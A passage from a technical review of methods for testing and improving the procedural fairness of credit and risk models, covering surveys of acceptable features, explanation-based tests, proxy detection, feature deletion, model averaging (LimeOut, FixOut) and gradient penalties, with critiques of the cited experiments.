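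The researchers then trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of the COMPAS features and looked for the most accurate model at each permitted level of unfairness, which is one minus the score. When they permitted no unfairness, the model could use no features. As they relaxed the limit, the best model added prior offenses first, then details of the charge. At an unfairness of 0.55, it replaced some of these features with age, which is highly predictive but which many workers considered unfair. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, too many to try, so for larger problems the researchers used a fast approximate search, which came close to the true optimum where they could check it.

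Models with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people, though they were somewhat less accurate. The researchers attribute the small gaps to their two datasets, in which the features people accepted carried little information about race. They warn that this may not hold for other datasets. If people accept a feature that is a strong proxy for race, a high process fairness score doesn't show whether outcomes are fair.

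### Consistent reasons and acceptable reasons

Wang and colleagues object that this definition considers only a model's inputs and ignores how the model uses them. Their counterexample is the ordinary COMPAS model, which would do badly in the survey because it used race. It passed their own test with a GPF_FAE of 0.619, even though its demographic parity gap was 0.239. In the run they plotted, the attributions for race favored neither group. They add that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for every new task, and may give different answers in different populations.

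The counterexample suggests that knowing that race is an input is not enough to establish how a model reasons. But Wang and colleagues accept half of the definition they criticize. They assumed that models trained only on fair features are fair, and they credit this assumption to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

A more basic reply is that consistent reasoning does not make a criterion acceptable. A lender could read every applicant's medical records, or count their friends' debts against them, in exactly the same way for every group. Matched applicants would get similar explanations, so GPF_FAE would be close to 1. The applicants could still complain that the lender had invaded their privacy or judged them on something irrelevant, and the explanation test cannot detect either problem.

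### Letting people correct the model

Some later studies gave lay people more control. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) showed the loan decisions of a model with 49 features to 58 people without a background in AI. The participants marked decisions, rather than features, as fair or unfair, and could change the weight of each feature. The researchers then reversed the outcome in every case marked unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model.

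The effect was small. With everyone's feedback combined, accuracy fell from 66.6 percent to between 65.0 and 66.1 percent, depending on how the researchers used the feedback. The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one between the two sexes rose from 0.76 to 0.77. Using the new feature weights as well as the fairness labels gave the same ratio as using the labels alone. This may be because the setting the researchers used controls how likely the training software is to consider a feature, not how much the finished model relies on it.

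More participants adjusted car ownership than any other feature; 39 changed its weight, with an average cut of 63 percent. Gender's weight was changed by 28 participants, with an average cut of 73 percent. But the 23 who adjusted age raised its weight by an average of 63 percent, and the 22 who adjusted marital status more than doubled its weight. So lay people may object to features that the law doesn't protect and want a model to rely more on some that it does. Taka and colleagues suspect that many participants were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan.

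*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a smaller study in which 18 participants wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit model. Some criteria excluded features from the model or limited their importance.

### Dividing the outcome gap among the features

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, start from the difference in outcomes and use Shapley values to divide it among the features. In their formula, each person's prediction counts as positive or negative depending on the person's group, divided by that group's share of the population. Because Shapley values are linear, this amounts to something simple. A feature's share of the gap is its average attribution in one group minus its average attribution in the other:

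$$\Phi_j=E[\phi_j\mid s=s_1]-E[\phi_j\mid s=s_2].$$

The shares add up to the gap in the average prediction:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=E[f(x)\mid s=s_1]-E[f(x)\mid s=s_2].$$

This method compares whole groups, while the explanation test compares matched pairs. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's share of the gap is its weight times the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. If one group earns more, income gets a share of the gap even when the model treats people with the same income identically. The total is a gap in predicted probabilities, so a lender that approves everyone above a cutoff may have a larger or smaller gap in its decisions.

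On the Adult dataset, marital status contributed more to the model's accuracy than any other feature and was also a major contributor to the gap between women and men. Begley and colleagues suggest weighing these two contributions against each other when deciding whether a feature is legitimate. This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but it doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy.

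The main advantage of the decomposition is that it shows the total gap, even when the share for one feature disappears. When Begley and colleagues retrained the model to suppress the influence of sex, the share for sex fell to zero, which on its own would have made the problem look solved. But the shares for marital status and relationship rose, the predictions stayed the same for more than 98 percent of the test data, and the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184.

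In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (2021), Belitz, Jiang and Bosch automated this trade-off by choosing features to maximize accuracy minus a weighted penalty for unfairness. They measured unfairness with six statistical metrics, so their method needs no survey, but someone still has to choose the metric and the weight.

Another option is to show such a breakdown to the people who make the decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a parole study in which participants saw a chart of each feature's contribution to a model's bias. In a pilot, people with no experience of such charts understood the direction and size of the contributions, but struggled with a note about their downstream effects. The researchers had no access to the COMPAS model, so they generated the contributions randomly. The study can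 therefore show how people respond to such charts, but not whether a real chart would identify the right features.

### Fixing one feature at a time in a credit model

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, look for features that would close the gap if every applicant had the same value. They begin by testing whether there is a gap to explain. For demographic parity, they sort applicants into four cells by sex and decision, and compare the number in each cell with the number to expect if approval had nothing to do with sex:

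$$F=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}.$$

This is the standard chi-squared test. As with GPF_FAE, passing it does not prove equality. The German credit data, as they code it, has 690 men and 310 women. If a lender approves about three quarters of them, a gap below roughly 6 percentage points is not significant. With a hundred times as many borrowers, the threshold would be about 0.6 points.

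If the test finds a gap, they give every applicant the same value of one feature, for example a loan of 12 months. They run the model again without retraining it and repeat the test. They do this for every value the feature can take and show the results in a "fairness partial dependence plot". A feature counts as a "candidate variable" if at least one value makes the gap no longer significant.

They trained six kinds of model on German credit without using sex as an input. Most passed the tests, but a neural network failed on demographic parity. One decision tree passed and another failed almost every test, although the two differed only in the range of settings that the software searched during training. This is a strong reason to check the finished model as well as the data.

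In the second tree, six of the 14 features were candidates: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and telephone. Five correlate with repayment, sex or both, while telephone has much weaker links to either. Hurlin and colleagues explain that several features can jointly reveal a borrower's sex, so fixing one of them may be enough to break the combination.

Neutralizing the telephone feature, by recording every applicant as having none, raised the p-value from 0.02 to 0.52. The AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Deleting features and retraining was less successful. Deleting credit history, purpose or savings left the gap significant, and deleting account status reduced the AUC to 0.673.

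These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers trained the tree, tested it and searched for suitable values on the same 1,000 borrowers, and a search through many values is likely to find some that pass by luck. They also applied the method to a larger dataset, with separate samples for training and testing. Another problem is that sex is coded unreliably in German credit.

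A candidate variable is also not necessarily one that the model uses unfairly. When account status was fixed at one particular value, the tree approved everyone. That left no gap between women and men, so the value counts as a solution. The method identifies features that can remove the gap, whether because they were helping to reveal sex or because fixing their value outweighs everything else.

### How lenders review variables

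Neutralizing a feature suits the way lenders check their models. According to Hurlin and colleagues, an internal validation team or the banking supervisor usually takes the finished model as given and tests its calibration, its stability over time and whether borrowers in the same risk grade are alike. Retraining is rarely possible at that stage. Banking rules typically bar sex as an input, so the review concerns the remaining variables. As Hurlin and colleagues described US fair-lending law in February 2024, a person challenging a lender had to show that a practice disadvantaged a protected group, and the lender then had to show that the practice was a business necessity. They offer their gap test as evidence for the first stage and the candidate variables as evidence for the second. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which classed credit scoring as high-risk. The law may have changed since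 then, so lenders would need to check it before relying on that account. Hurlin and colleagues also describe a stricter procedure, the "input accountability test" of Bartlett and coauthors, which uses a regression to predict repayment from one variable at a time and excludes the variable if the prediction errors correlate with the protected attribute.

### Features that encode the group and influence the output

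To defend a variable, a reviewer needs to know whether the model uses it as a proxy for a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this proxy use. A model has proxy use if the result of one of its intermediate calculations, such as a single test in a decision tree, is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final output.

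They measure association with entropy, written $H$, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. For an intermediate result $X$ and a protected attribute $Z$,

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}.$$

The measure is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Suppose a town has four zip codes of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely black. If a lender tests whether applicants live in either of the white zip codes, the result is a perfect proxy for race, and the association is 1. If it tests whether they live in either of two zip codes, one white and one black, the association is 0, even though the lender could have determined everyone's race from the same data. The full zip code scores 0.5, because it reveals race but race only narrows the zip code down to two. Datta and colleagues want the measure to work in both directions because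 almost any large set of features can predict race, so a one-way rule would rule out nearly every model.

Influence is the probability that a person's decision changes when we replace the intermediate result with that of someone chosen at random. The analyst sets a minimum for both quantities.

Inspecting a model's internals can reveal proxies that are not apparent from its decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that favors white zip codes but also offers loans to people who have expressed little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The offers then show no association with race, although the model still sorts people by race in an intermediate step. Finding such proxies requires access to the model's workings, which an outside auditor may not have. Datta and colleagues also say that their method does not address a developer who deliberately writes the model to evade it.

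They trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset without sex as an input. Its first test was on relationship status, which was strongly associated with sex and strongly influenced the result. They think most reviewers would reject this use. A tree trained on Japanese credit data relied on joblessness, which was more closely associated with gender than the model's decisions were, but they note that a lender might justify it as a business necessity. Their definition therefore counts proxy use as proxy discrimination only if a human expert finds the particular use inappropriate.

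### Proxies made of several features

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to models that add up weighted features. Here an intermediate calculation, or component, can include any fraction of each term:

$$P=\sum_j\alpha_j w_j x_j,\qquad 0\le\alpha_j\le 1.$$

Its association is the squared correlation between $P$ and the protected attribute, and its influence is the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the model's output.

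Including combinations matters because a feature that is uncorrelated with group membership can still form a proxy for it when combined with another feature. If $x_2$ is random noise and $x_1$ is group membership minus the same noise, then $x_1+x_2$ is exactly group membership. Yeom and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, with the difference between the percentages of black and white residents as the protected attribute. The strongest association between any single input and this attribute was 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. A test that examines each feature separately, like the explanation test, cannot find such a combination.

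Yeom and colleagues also let a reviewer declare one variable exempt. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy without that variable and is not much more closely associated with the group than the exempt variable is by itself. They tried this on a linear imitation of the Chicago police's model of who will be involved in a shooting. The imitation had only weak proxies for race, and after they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. In the community data, exempting any one variable made little difference because others could take its place.

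### One model, different flags

A hypothetical lender has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B. Its model adds half a point for every 1,000 dollars of income, adds 6 points for living in the north of town and subtracts 10 points if a close friend has defaulted on a loan. The lender approves everyone with an above-average score. Incomes average 54,000 dollars in group A and 46,000 in group B, with a standard deviation of 20,000 in each. In group A, 80 percent of applicants live in the north, compared with 40 percent in group B. In each group, 20 percent have a close friend who defaulted. If incomes are normally distributed and the features are unrelated within each group, the lender approves about 62 percent of group A and 39 percent of group B.

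The table adds an invented survey to the figures that follow from this description.

| Feature | People who consider it fair | Share of the gap in average scores | Association with group | Influence on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95% | 4.0 points | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Area | 60% | 2.4 points | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Friend's default | 25% | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.12 |

If majority opinion decides, the survey flags only the friend's default, which has nothing to do with the gap. The Shapley decomposition puts income first. With minimums of 0.10 for association and 0.05 for influence, area is the only single feature that counts as a proxy. (A full search would also find area combined with part of the income term. If the lender exempts income, every proxy that remains depends on area.)

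The method of Hurlin and colleagues also flags income. If the lender records everyone's income as 55,000 dollars, it approves exactly those applicants who have no friend in default, which is 80 percent of each group. This removes the gap between the groups, but it does so by making the feature that most people consider unfair decide every case. Fixing the area still leaves a gap of about 14 percentage points, and fixing the friend's default leaves at least 18, so neither would count as a candidate in a sample of 1,000 applicants.

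The explanation test would probably flag nothing. With enough applicants, almost everyone has a counterpart in the other group who lives in the same area, earns nearly the same amount and gives the same answer about friends, and the model treats the two alike.

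## Removing flagged features and retraining

Whichever method flags the features, the simplest response is to delete them from the data and train a new model on the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this fix on the nine unfair models they had built to check GPF_FAE.

### Deletion on nine datasets

Each model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units (64 for German credit and KDD). Wang and colleagues ran the explanation test on it, deleted every feature that the test flagged, trained a new network and measured fairness and accuracy again. They did this ten times per dataset with different random seeds.

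Before the flagged features were removed, no model averaged a GPF_FAE above 0.012. After retraining without them, the score was higher on all nine datasets and at or near 1.0 on six. The outcome gaps also shrank, and on many datasets they fell below the 0.10 threshold for fair outcomes.

| Dataset | Score at or near 1.0 afterwards | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Retraining time in seconds |
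|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no | 85.1% | 84.9% | 0.2 | 3.76 |
| Dutch | yes | 83.7% | 82.0% | 1.7 | 4.42 |
| LSAT | no | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0.0 | 2.44 |
| COMPAS | yes | 68.1% | 68.0% | 0.1 | 1.15 |
| German credit | no | 79.7% | 78.0% | 1.7 | 1.76 |
| KDD | yes | 94.0% | 93.3% | 0.7 | 9.70 |
| Bank | yes | 86.2% | 86.1% | 0.1 | 3.93 |
| Default | yes | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.2 | 2.82 |
| Synthetic | yes | 83.1% | 81.1% | 2.0 | 1.35 |
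| Average | | 83.3% | 82.5% | 0.8 | 3.48 |

Accuracy fell most on the synthetic data, which is unsurprising because two of its four features were removed. On five datasets it fell by 0.2 points or less. Retraining was quick. Finding the features to remove was slower, taking about 200 seconds per model on average with SHAP.

### How much did the explanation test contribute?

Wang and colleagues made six of the nine models unfair by resampling the data or, for COMPAS and LSAT, by rewarding a larger demographic parity gap. Deleting features may work better on unfairness introduced this way than on unfairness a lender would find in its own model. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the reward when they retrained the COMPAS and LSAT models. If they didn't, some of the improvement came from dropping the reward.

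A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues don't compare their fix with deleting the protected attribute alone, which needs no explanations. On Default the two are identical, because the test flagged only sex in every run. On COMPAS the average of 1.4 flags and standard deviation of 0.52 imply that the test flagged one feature in six runs and two in the other four. So on these datasets the explanation test may have added little to deleting the protected attribute. The comparison would be most informative on Adult and KDD, where the test flagged more features.

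The experiments also do not include a control that deletes the same number of features at random. This control would matter because deleting any features may raise GPF_FAE, even if the model is no fairer. If the pairs are matched only on the remaining features, close matches become easier to find, and closer matches raise GPF_FAE whatever the model does.

On the synthetic data, the test always flagged the protected attribute and its proxy, so the retrained network used only $x_1$ and $x_2$, exactly like the model that Wang and colleagues had built to be fair. That model had a demographic parity gap of 0.015, compared with 0.251 for the unfair model. But its equalized odds gap was 0.119, hardly better than the unfair model's 0.126. Members of the disadvantaged group needed higher values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to get a positive label, so a model that uses only those two features correctly classifies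 a larger share of that group's positives than of the other group's. The unfair model had the opposite bias, but the equalized odds formula takes absolute values, so the two gaps are similar.

### One pass or several

Wang and colleagues flag and remove features only once. The list of flagged features describes the original model, and the retrained model may rely more on other features, including proxies for the removed ones. Repeating the test on the retrained model therefore makes sense, especially when the score is still well below 1, as it is on the Adult, LSAT and German credit datasets.

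Repeating the cycle until the test flags nothing is riskier. The test also flags legitimate predictors that are hard to match, such as working hours, and could flag more of them in each round. A lender could end up with a model that passes because it has hardly any information left. A safer procedure would set a limit on the loss of accuracy beforehand, have someone review each feature before it is removed, and reserve some data for a final measurement.

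The flags also vary between runs, perhaps partly because each run draws its pairs at random. Wang and colleagues delete every feature that the test flags in a given model. An auditor could instead repeat the test on that model several times, with new pairs each time, and delete only the features that it flags in most of the repeats. With SHAP, ten repeats on Adult would take about 42 minutes at the speed Wang and colleagues report.

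### A different model

Deleting features and retraining produces a new model, whose logic may differ from the old one's in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues consider this the method's biggest drawback. To illustrate, they reduced the Default data to two dimensions and plotted where each model switches from a negative to a positive prediction. The retrained model's boundary moved noticeably on one side of the plot. The boundary of a model they adjusted with a penalty, without retraining from scratch, stayed close to the original.

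The plot is weak evidence because it covers one dataset, reduces 23 features to two dimensions, and lacks a baseline. Two neural networks that use the same features can make different decisions merely because they started from different random weights. A lender could train a second model with all the features and count how many applicants get a different decision than they did from the original model, then make the same count for the model without the flagged features. The amount by which the second count exceeds the first is the effect of removing those features. This change matters because a bank that has already validated a model may have to validate the new one from the beginning.

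### Measuring what a deletion would do

Deleting features one at a time can also serve as a test. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, score a feature by training a model with it and another without it:

$$\rho_j=h(\text{model without feature }j)-h(\text{model with all features}).$$

Here $h$ is any measure of unfair outcomes, such as the demographic parity gap. A negative score means that deleting the feature makes outcomes fairer. The same subtraction with accuracy in place of $h$ shows how much deleting the feature changes accuracy.

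In simulated data with ten features, five affected the outcome, and two of those five were correlated with the protected attribute. Those two correctly received strongly negative fairness scores. In the Adult dataset, being a husband had the most negative score. Working hours harmed fairness but mattered a great deal for accuracy, so deleting them would trade accuracy for fairness. In the German credit dataset, the duration and amount of the loan helped prediction without harming fairness.

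Retraining small models takes little time. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, retraining the Adult network once for each of its 14 features would take less than a minute, compared with about four minutes for the explanation test. However, the score measures outcomes, so it can't replace a test of the model's reasoning.

Little and colleagues split categories into separate yes-or-no features, which gives Adult 96 of them. To avoid retraining 96 times, they train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features, and compare the models that lack a given feature with the whole collection. This probably overstates the benefit of deleting a feature that has close substitutes, because a small model that lacks "husband" will usually lack "male" too, whereas a full model without "husband" would still have "male".

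### Averaging models that each leave something out

Before Wang and colleagues' work, Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) at the University of Lorraine had tried to avoid the accuracy loss caused by deleting features. *LimeOut* starts from features that the user names as sensitive, meaning that a model should not rely on them. These need not be protected attributes. For the German credit data, they included having a registered telephone, because some people withhold their number for privacy.

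LimeOut uses LIME, an attribution method that makes many altered copies of a person's data, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights of the linear model are the attributions. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Explain a varied sample of predictions with LIME and combine the attributions into one ranking of features.
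2. If at least two sensitive features are in the top ten, treat the model as unfair. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. For each sensitive feature in the top ten, train a model without that feature.
4. Train one more model without any of them.
5. Average the probabilities that all these models predict.

With $i$ sensitive features in the top ten, there are $i+1$ models, and the final prediction is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{k=1}^{i+1}P_k(x).$$

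On the Adult dataset, the sensitive features were race, sex and marital status, so LimeOut averaged four models. It also averaged four models on the German credit dataset, where the sensitive features were telephone, foreign worker status and the code that combines sex with marital status.

| Data and type of model | Original accuracy | All three features deleted | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
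| Adult, logistic regression | 82.65% | 81.97% | 84.18% |
| Adult, random forest | 83.49% | 81.6% | 83.86% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.67% | 69% | 74.67% |

The averaged model performed at least as well as the original in every case, while simply deleting the features lowered performance by up to 5.7 points. Bhargava and colleagues also report less reliance on the sensitive features. In the logistic regression on Adult, the contribution of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, and race and marital status dropped out of the ten most important features.

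Averaging several models often improves accuracy by itself, though, and the paper does not compare its results with an average of four models that all use every feature. The gain on Adult may therefore come entirely from averaging.

LimeOut removes each sensitive feature from only two models, the one that omits it alone and the one that omits all of them. The other $i-1$ models still use it. On Adult, with three sensitive features, half of the models take race as an input, so two people who differ only in race can still get different predictions. LimeOut therefore reduces the reliance on race but doesn't end it, and a lender barred from using sex as an input could not use the method to address reliance on sex.

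LimeOut did nothing when only one sensitive feature reached the top ten, as in the random forest on German credit. Bhargava and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest deleting the feature. Deleting it from the German credit model even raised the accuracy.

### FixOut and later tests

*Making ML models fairer through explanations* (2020) examined LimeOut's effect on outcomes. In the same year, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020), in *FixOut*, summarized that work as showing consistent improvements on five outcome measures and generalized the method. FixOut accepts any attribution method, and it replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

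$$w_t=\frac{c_t}{1+\sum_u c_u},\qquad w_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_u c_u}.$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of the model that omits sensitive feature $t$ alone, and $w_{\text{all}}$ is the weight of the model that omits all such features. The quantity $c_t$ is the feature's contribution, rescaled so that the largest contribution in the top ten becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0. The more the original model relied on a feature, the more weight goes to the model without it.

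For example, one of their models on Adult used AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. Marital status had the largest contribution, 2.57 in absolute value, and sex had 0.45. Race was not in the top ten. The formula then gives a weight of 0.47 to the model without marital status, 0.06 to the model without sex and 0.47 to the model without either. Marital status is therefore used only in the model with a weight of 0.06, while sex is used in one with a weight of 0.47. This agrees well with the reported contributions, which fell by 94 percent for marital status and only 45 percent for sex.

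Meanwhile, the contribution of "relationship" more than doubled in size, from 1.15 to 2.49, making it the most important feature. "Relationship" is an obvious proxy for sex, but nobody had named it as sensitive.

Alves and colleagues tested FixOut with SHAP on Adult, German credit, Default, a set of 92,793 US mortgage records and a larger version of the law school data. They trained four types of model on each and repeated the experiment 30 times. On Default, three of the four types passed the fairness check, so FixOut did not change them. In the other cases, accuracy mostly stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The largest change was on German credit, where the accuracy of one type of model rose from 74.2 to 76.1 percent.

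Removing the features had mixed effects on outcomes. On German credit, the gaps in positive predictions and true-positive rates shrank, but the gap in false-positive rates nearly reversed. On Adult, the outcome measures barely changed, and one got worse. The rise of "relationship" may explain this, at least for AdaBoost, because that feature still let the model distinguish most husbands from most wives.

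The attribution method can determine whether a model appears to need fixing. All four types of model on the mortgage data had passed as fair with LIME, but FixOut classified them as unfair with SHAP.

A follow-up by Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021), *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, extended FixOut to cases with a single sensitive feature. Both of FixOut's models then omit that feature, so the method becomes plain deletion. The follow-up also replaced the fixed top ten with a list whose length is set automatically, by cutting features from the bottom until the shape of the distribution of contributions changes by more than a threshold. The user still has to choose the threshold, which strongly affects how many models count as unfair. For logistic regression on German credit with LIME, a threshold of 0.5 kept 9.9 features on average, and 47 of 50 models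 counted as unfair. A threshold of 3 kept 2.6 features on average, and 8 of 50 models counted as unfair. Alves and colleagues recommend a value between 0.5 and 1.

They also applied FixOut to a classifier of offensive tweets, with words as features, and met the same problem with averaging. With seven sensitive words, six of the eight models still use any given word. They therefore deleted words in groups, so that there are fewer models and each word is missing from a larger share of them. In a random forest, this reduced the contribution of each of the seven words by between 46 and 95 percent compared with deleting them one at a time. Grouping would also work for tabular data, and if all the sensitive features are in one group, it too becomes plain deletion.

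*Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) applied the LimeOut approach to demographic data with four types of classifier. It again reported that the classifiers relied less on sensitive features without losing accuracy. FixOut has since become part of a startup project.

### Weighing unfairness while choosing features

Deletion starts from a finished model. Belitz and colleagues instead decide which features to let in. They measure the benefit of adding a feature to a model as the change in

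$$\text{AUC}-w\times\text{unfairness},$$

where AUC is the measure of ranking accuracy that appeared in the credit scoring study, and $w$ is the "unfairness weight". At $w=0$ this is ordinary feature selection.

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 and an unfairness of 0.05. Adding feature A would raise the AUC to 0.80 but double the unfairness to 0.10. Adding feature B would raise the AUC only to 0.77 and leave the unfairness unchanged. At $w=0$, A is the better choice. At $w=1$, the increase in unfairness from A cancels out its gain in AUC, so B is the better choice. The two features are equally good at $w=0.6$.

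Belitz and colleagues tried five weights between 0 and 4 on four datasets, one of them simulated, with three types of classifier and six measures of unfairness. In most of the 72 combinations, unfairness fell as the weight rose, and accuracy generally fell in proportion. A few combinations had little unfairness to begin with, and changing the weight affected neither their unfairness nor their accuracy. The method also chose sensitive features less often as the weight rose.

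This lets the user adjust how much a feature's usefulness counts against its effect on the gap, so a feature that slightly widens the gap can stay if it is useful enough. Neither Wang and colleagues' rule nor LimeOut's top ten allows for this.

But the penalty depends only on the model's decisions. If a model already favors men, adding a feature that favors women narrows the gap and lowers the penalty, even if men and women with the same finances then get their loans for different reasons. Belitz and colleagues describe their method as inspired by procedural fairness, and it does choose sensitive features less often, which is some evidence that it makes the process fairer. A lender who wanted the model to decide similar applications for similar reasons would still have to compare explanations afterwards or include a measure like GPF_FAE in the penalty.

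## Penalizing a model's reliance on flagged features

Deleting a flagged feature requires training a new model. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that modifies the existing model instead. They left the flagged features in the data and continued training the model with a penalty for relying on them.

### Continuing the training with a penalty

The penalty comes from a 2020 paper by Dimanov and coauthors, who used it to show that a model can have tiny attributions for sex or race and still produce unfair outcomes. They applied it only to the protected attribute, while Wang and colleagues apply it to every feature their test flags, including any proxies for that attribute.

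Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal L$, which is small when the model gives a high probability to each person's true label. The new training minimizes

$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L+\alpha\,\zeta,\qquad \zeta=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{flagged}}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_k^{(i)}}\right|.$$

Here $m$ is the number of people in the training data, $\ell_i$ is the loss for person $i$, and $x_k^{(i)}$ is that person's value of flagged feature $k$. The explanation penalty $\zeta$ is large when small changes in the flagged features would change the loss a lot, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy. (The published formula has the whole model's loss inside the derivative. If the software averages that loss over everyone first, each gradient already contains a factor of $1/m$, and the second $1/m$ makes the penalty negligible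 on a large dataset. Anyone reimplementing the method should use each person's own loss.)

The algorithm repeats four steps 200 times:

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the current model on the training data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each flagged feature for every person, and combine the absolute values into $\zeta$.
3. Add $\alpha\zeta$ to the cross-entropy loss.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total.

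The explanation test runs only once, on the original model, so the list of penalized features never changes. The penalty also does not depend on which group a person belongs to. In an earlier example, a model multiplied income by 0.5 for northerners and by 0.3 for southerners. If the test flags income in that model, the penalty pushes both numbers towards zero, although the unfairness lies in the difference between them.

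Wang and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 100. With small values, accuracy hardly changed but $\zeta$ stayed large, so the model kept using the flagged features. Large values severely reduced accuracy. Between 10 and 20, the results were stable, with a low $\zeta$ and a moderate loss of accuracy, and they chose 15 for all nine datasets.

### Results on nine datasets

GPF_FAE rose significantly after the extra training. The outcome gaps also shrank, though Wang and colleagues say only that they improved "to some extent". Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average, or 1.3 points without the synthetic data.

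| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1% | 84.0% | 1.1 | 30.11 |
| Dutch | 83.7% | 80.7% | 3.0 | 41.17 |
| LSAT | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0.0 | 13.90 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 67.9% | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| German credit | 79.7% | 76.7% | 3.0 | 1.51 |
| KDD | 94.0% | 91.9% | 2.1 | 89.73 |
| Bank | 86.2% | 85.4% | 0.8 | 24.58 |
| Default | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.2 | 21.20 |
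| Synthetic | 83.1% | 77.6% | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| Average | 83.3% | 81.5% | 1.8 | 24.97 |

Deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, less than the penalty did. It did better on seven datasets and equally well on LSAT and Default. It was also faster on average, but this hardly matters in practice, because finding the flagged features with SHAP takes much longer than either fix.

The improvement on COMPAS and LSAT is hard to interpret because the extra training uses plain cross-entropy, which also removes the reward that had made those two models unfair. A control with 200 more iterations and $\alpha=0$ would show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, but the paper doesn't report one.

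### Why the penalty costs more than deletion

On the synthetic data, the penalized network reached an accuracy of only 77.6 percent, while the network retrained after deleting the flagged features reached 81.1 percent. This is odd, because a penalized network can always match the retrained one by setting its weights on the flagged inputs to zero. That makes $\zeta$ zero, and the rest of the network can then be identical to the retrained one, which has the same number of hidden units. Losing the information in the flagged features therefore can't explain the 3.5-point difference.

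The most likely cause is the training. In a neural network, all the features pass through the same hidden units, so with a penalty weight of 15, training may reduce the penalty fastest by weakening units that are also needed to process the legitimate features. Wang and colleagues report that 200 iterations are enough for the training to converge, but it may have converged on a poor solution.

One could easily check this by setting the trained model's weights on the flagged inputs to zero, holding them there and continuing to train the other weights. Because the features are standardized, this is the same as giving everyone the average value of each flagged feature. It would remove all reliance on those features while still starting from the old model. If it matched the accuracy of deletion, there would be little reason to use the penalty when the aim is to remove a feature's influence completely.

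### Closeness to the old model, and control

Wang and colleagues' main argument for the penalty is that the modified model stays more faithful to the original, but their plot of the Default data is weak evidence for this. The formula's cross-entropy term compares the new predictions with the true labels, and no term compares them with the original model's predictions, so any closeness comes only from starting with the original parameters.

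If accuracy falls by 5.5 points, the old and new models must disagree about at least 5.5 percent of people. On the synthetic data, then, the penalty changed at least 5.5 percent of decisions, and deletion changed at least 2.0 percent. The actual percentages may be higher, so these minimums do not establish which new model is closer to the old one, but they do not support the claim that the penalized model is closer. A lender who needs the new model to resemble the old one could add another term to the loss that grows with the difference between their predictions.

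The penalty allows finer control than deletion, which removes a feature entirely. By adjusting $\alpha$, a lender could reduce a model's reliance on working hours without giving up all of their predictive value. But each new value of $\alpha$ requires another training run and another check of fairness and accuracy. The method also needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees and random forests. And since the model keeps the flagged features as inputs, a lender barred from using sex as an input would still have to delete it.

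### What the gradient of the loss measures

The penalty uses the gradient of the loss, which is different from the gradient of the prediction. Let $z$ be the model's output before its last step, known as the logit, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the predicted probability of a positive label. The cross-entropy loss for a person with true label $y$ is

$$\ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. When we multiply the two, the factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, so

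$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_k}=(p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_k}.$$

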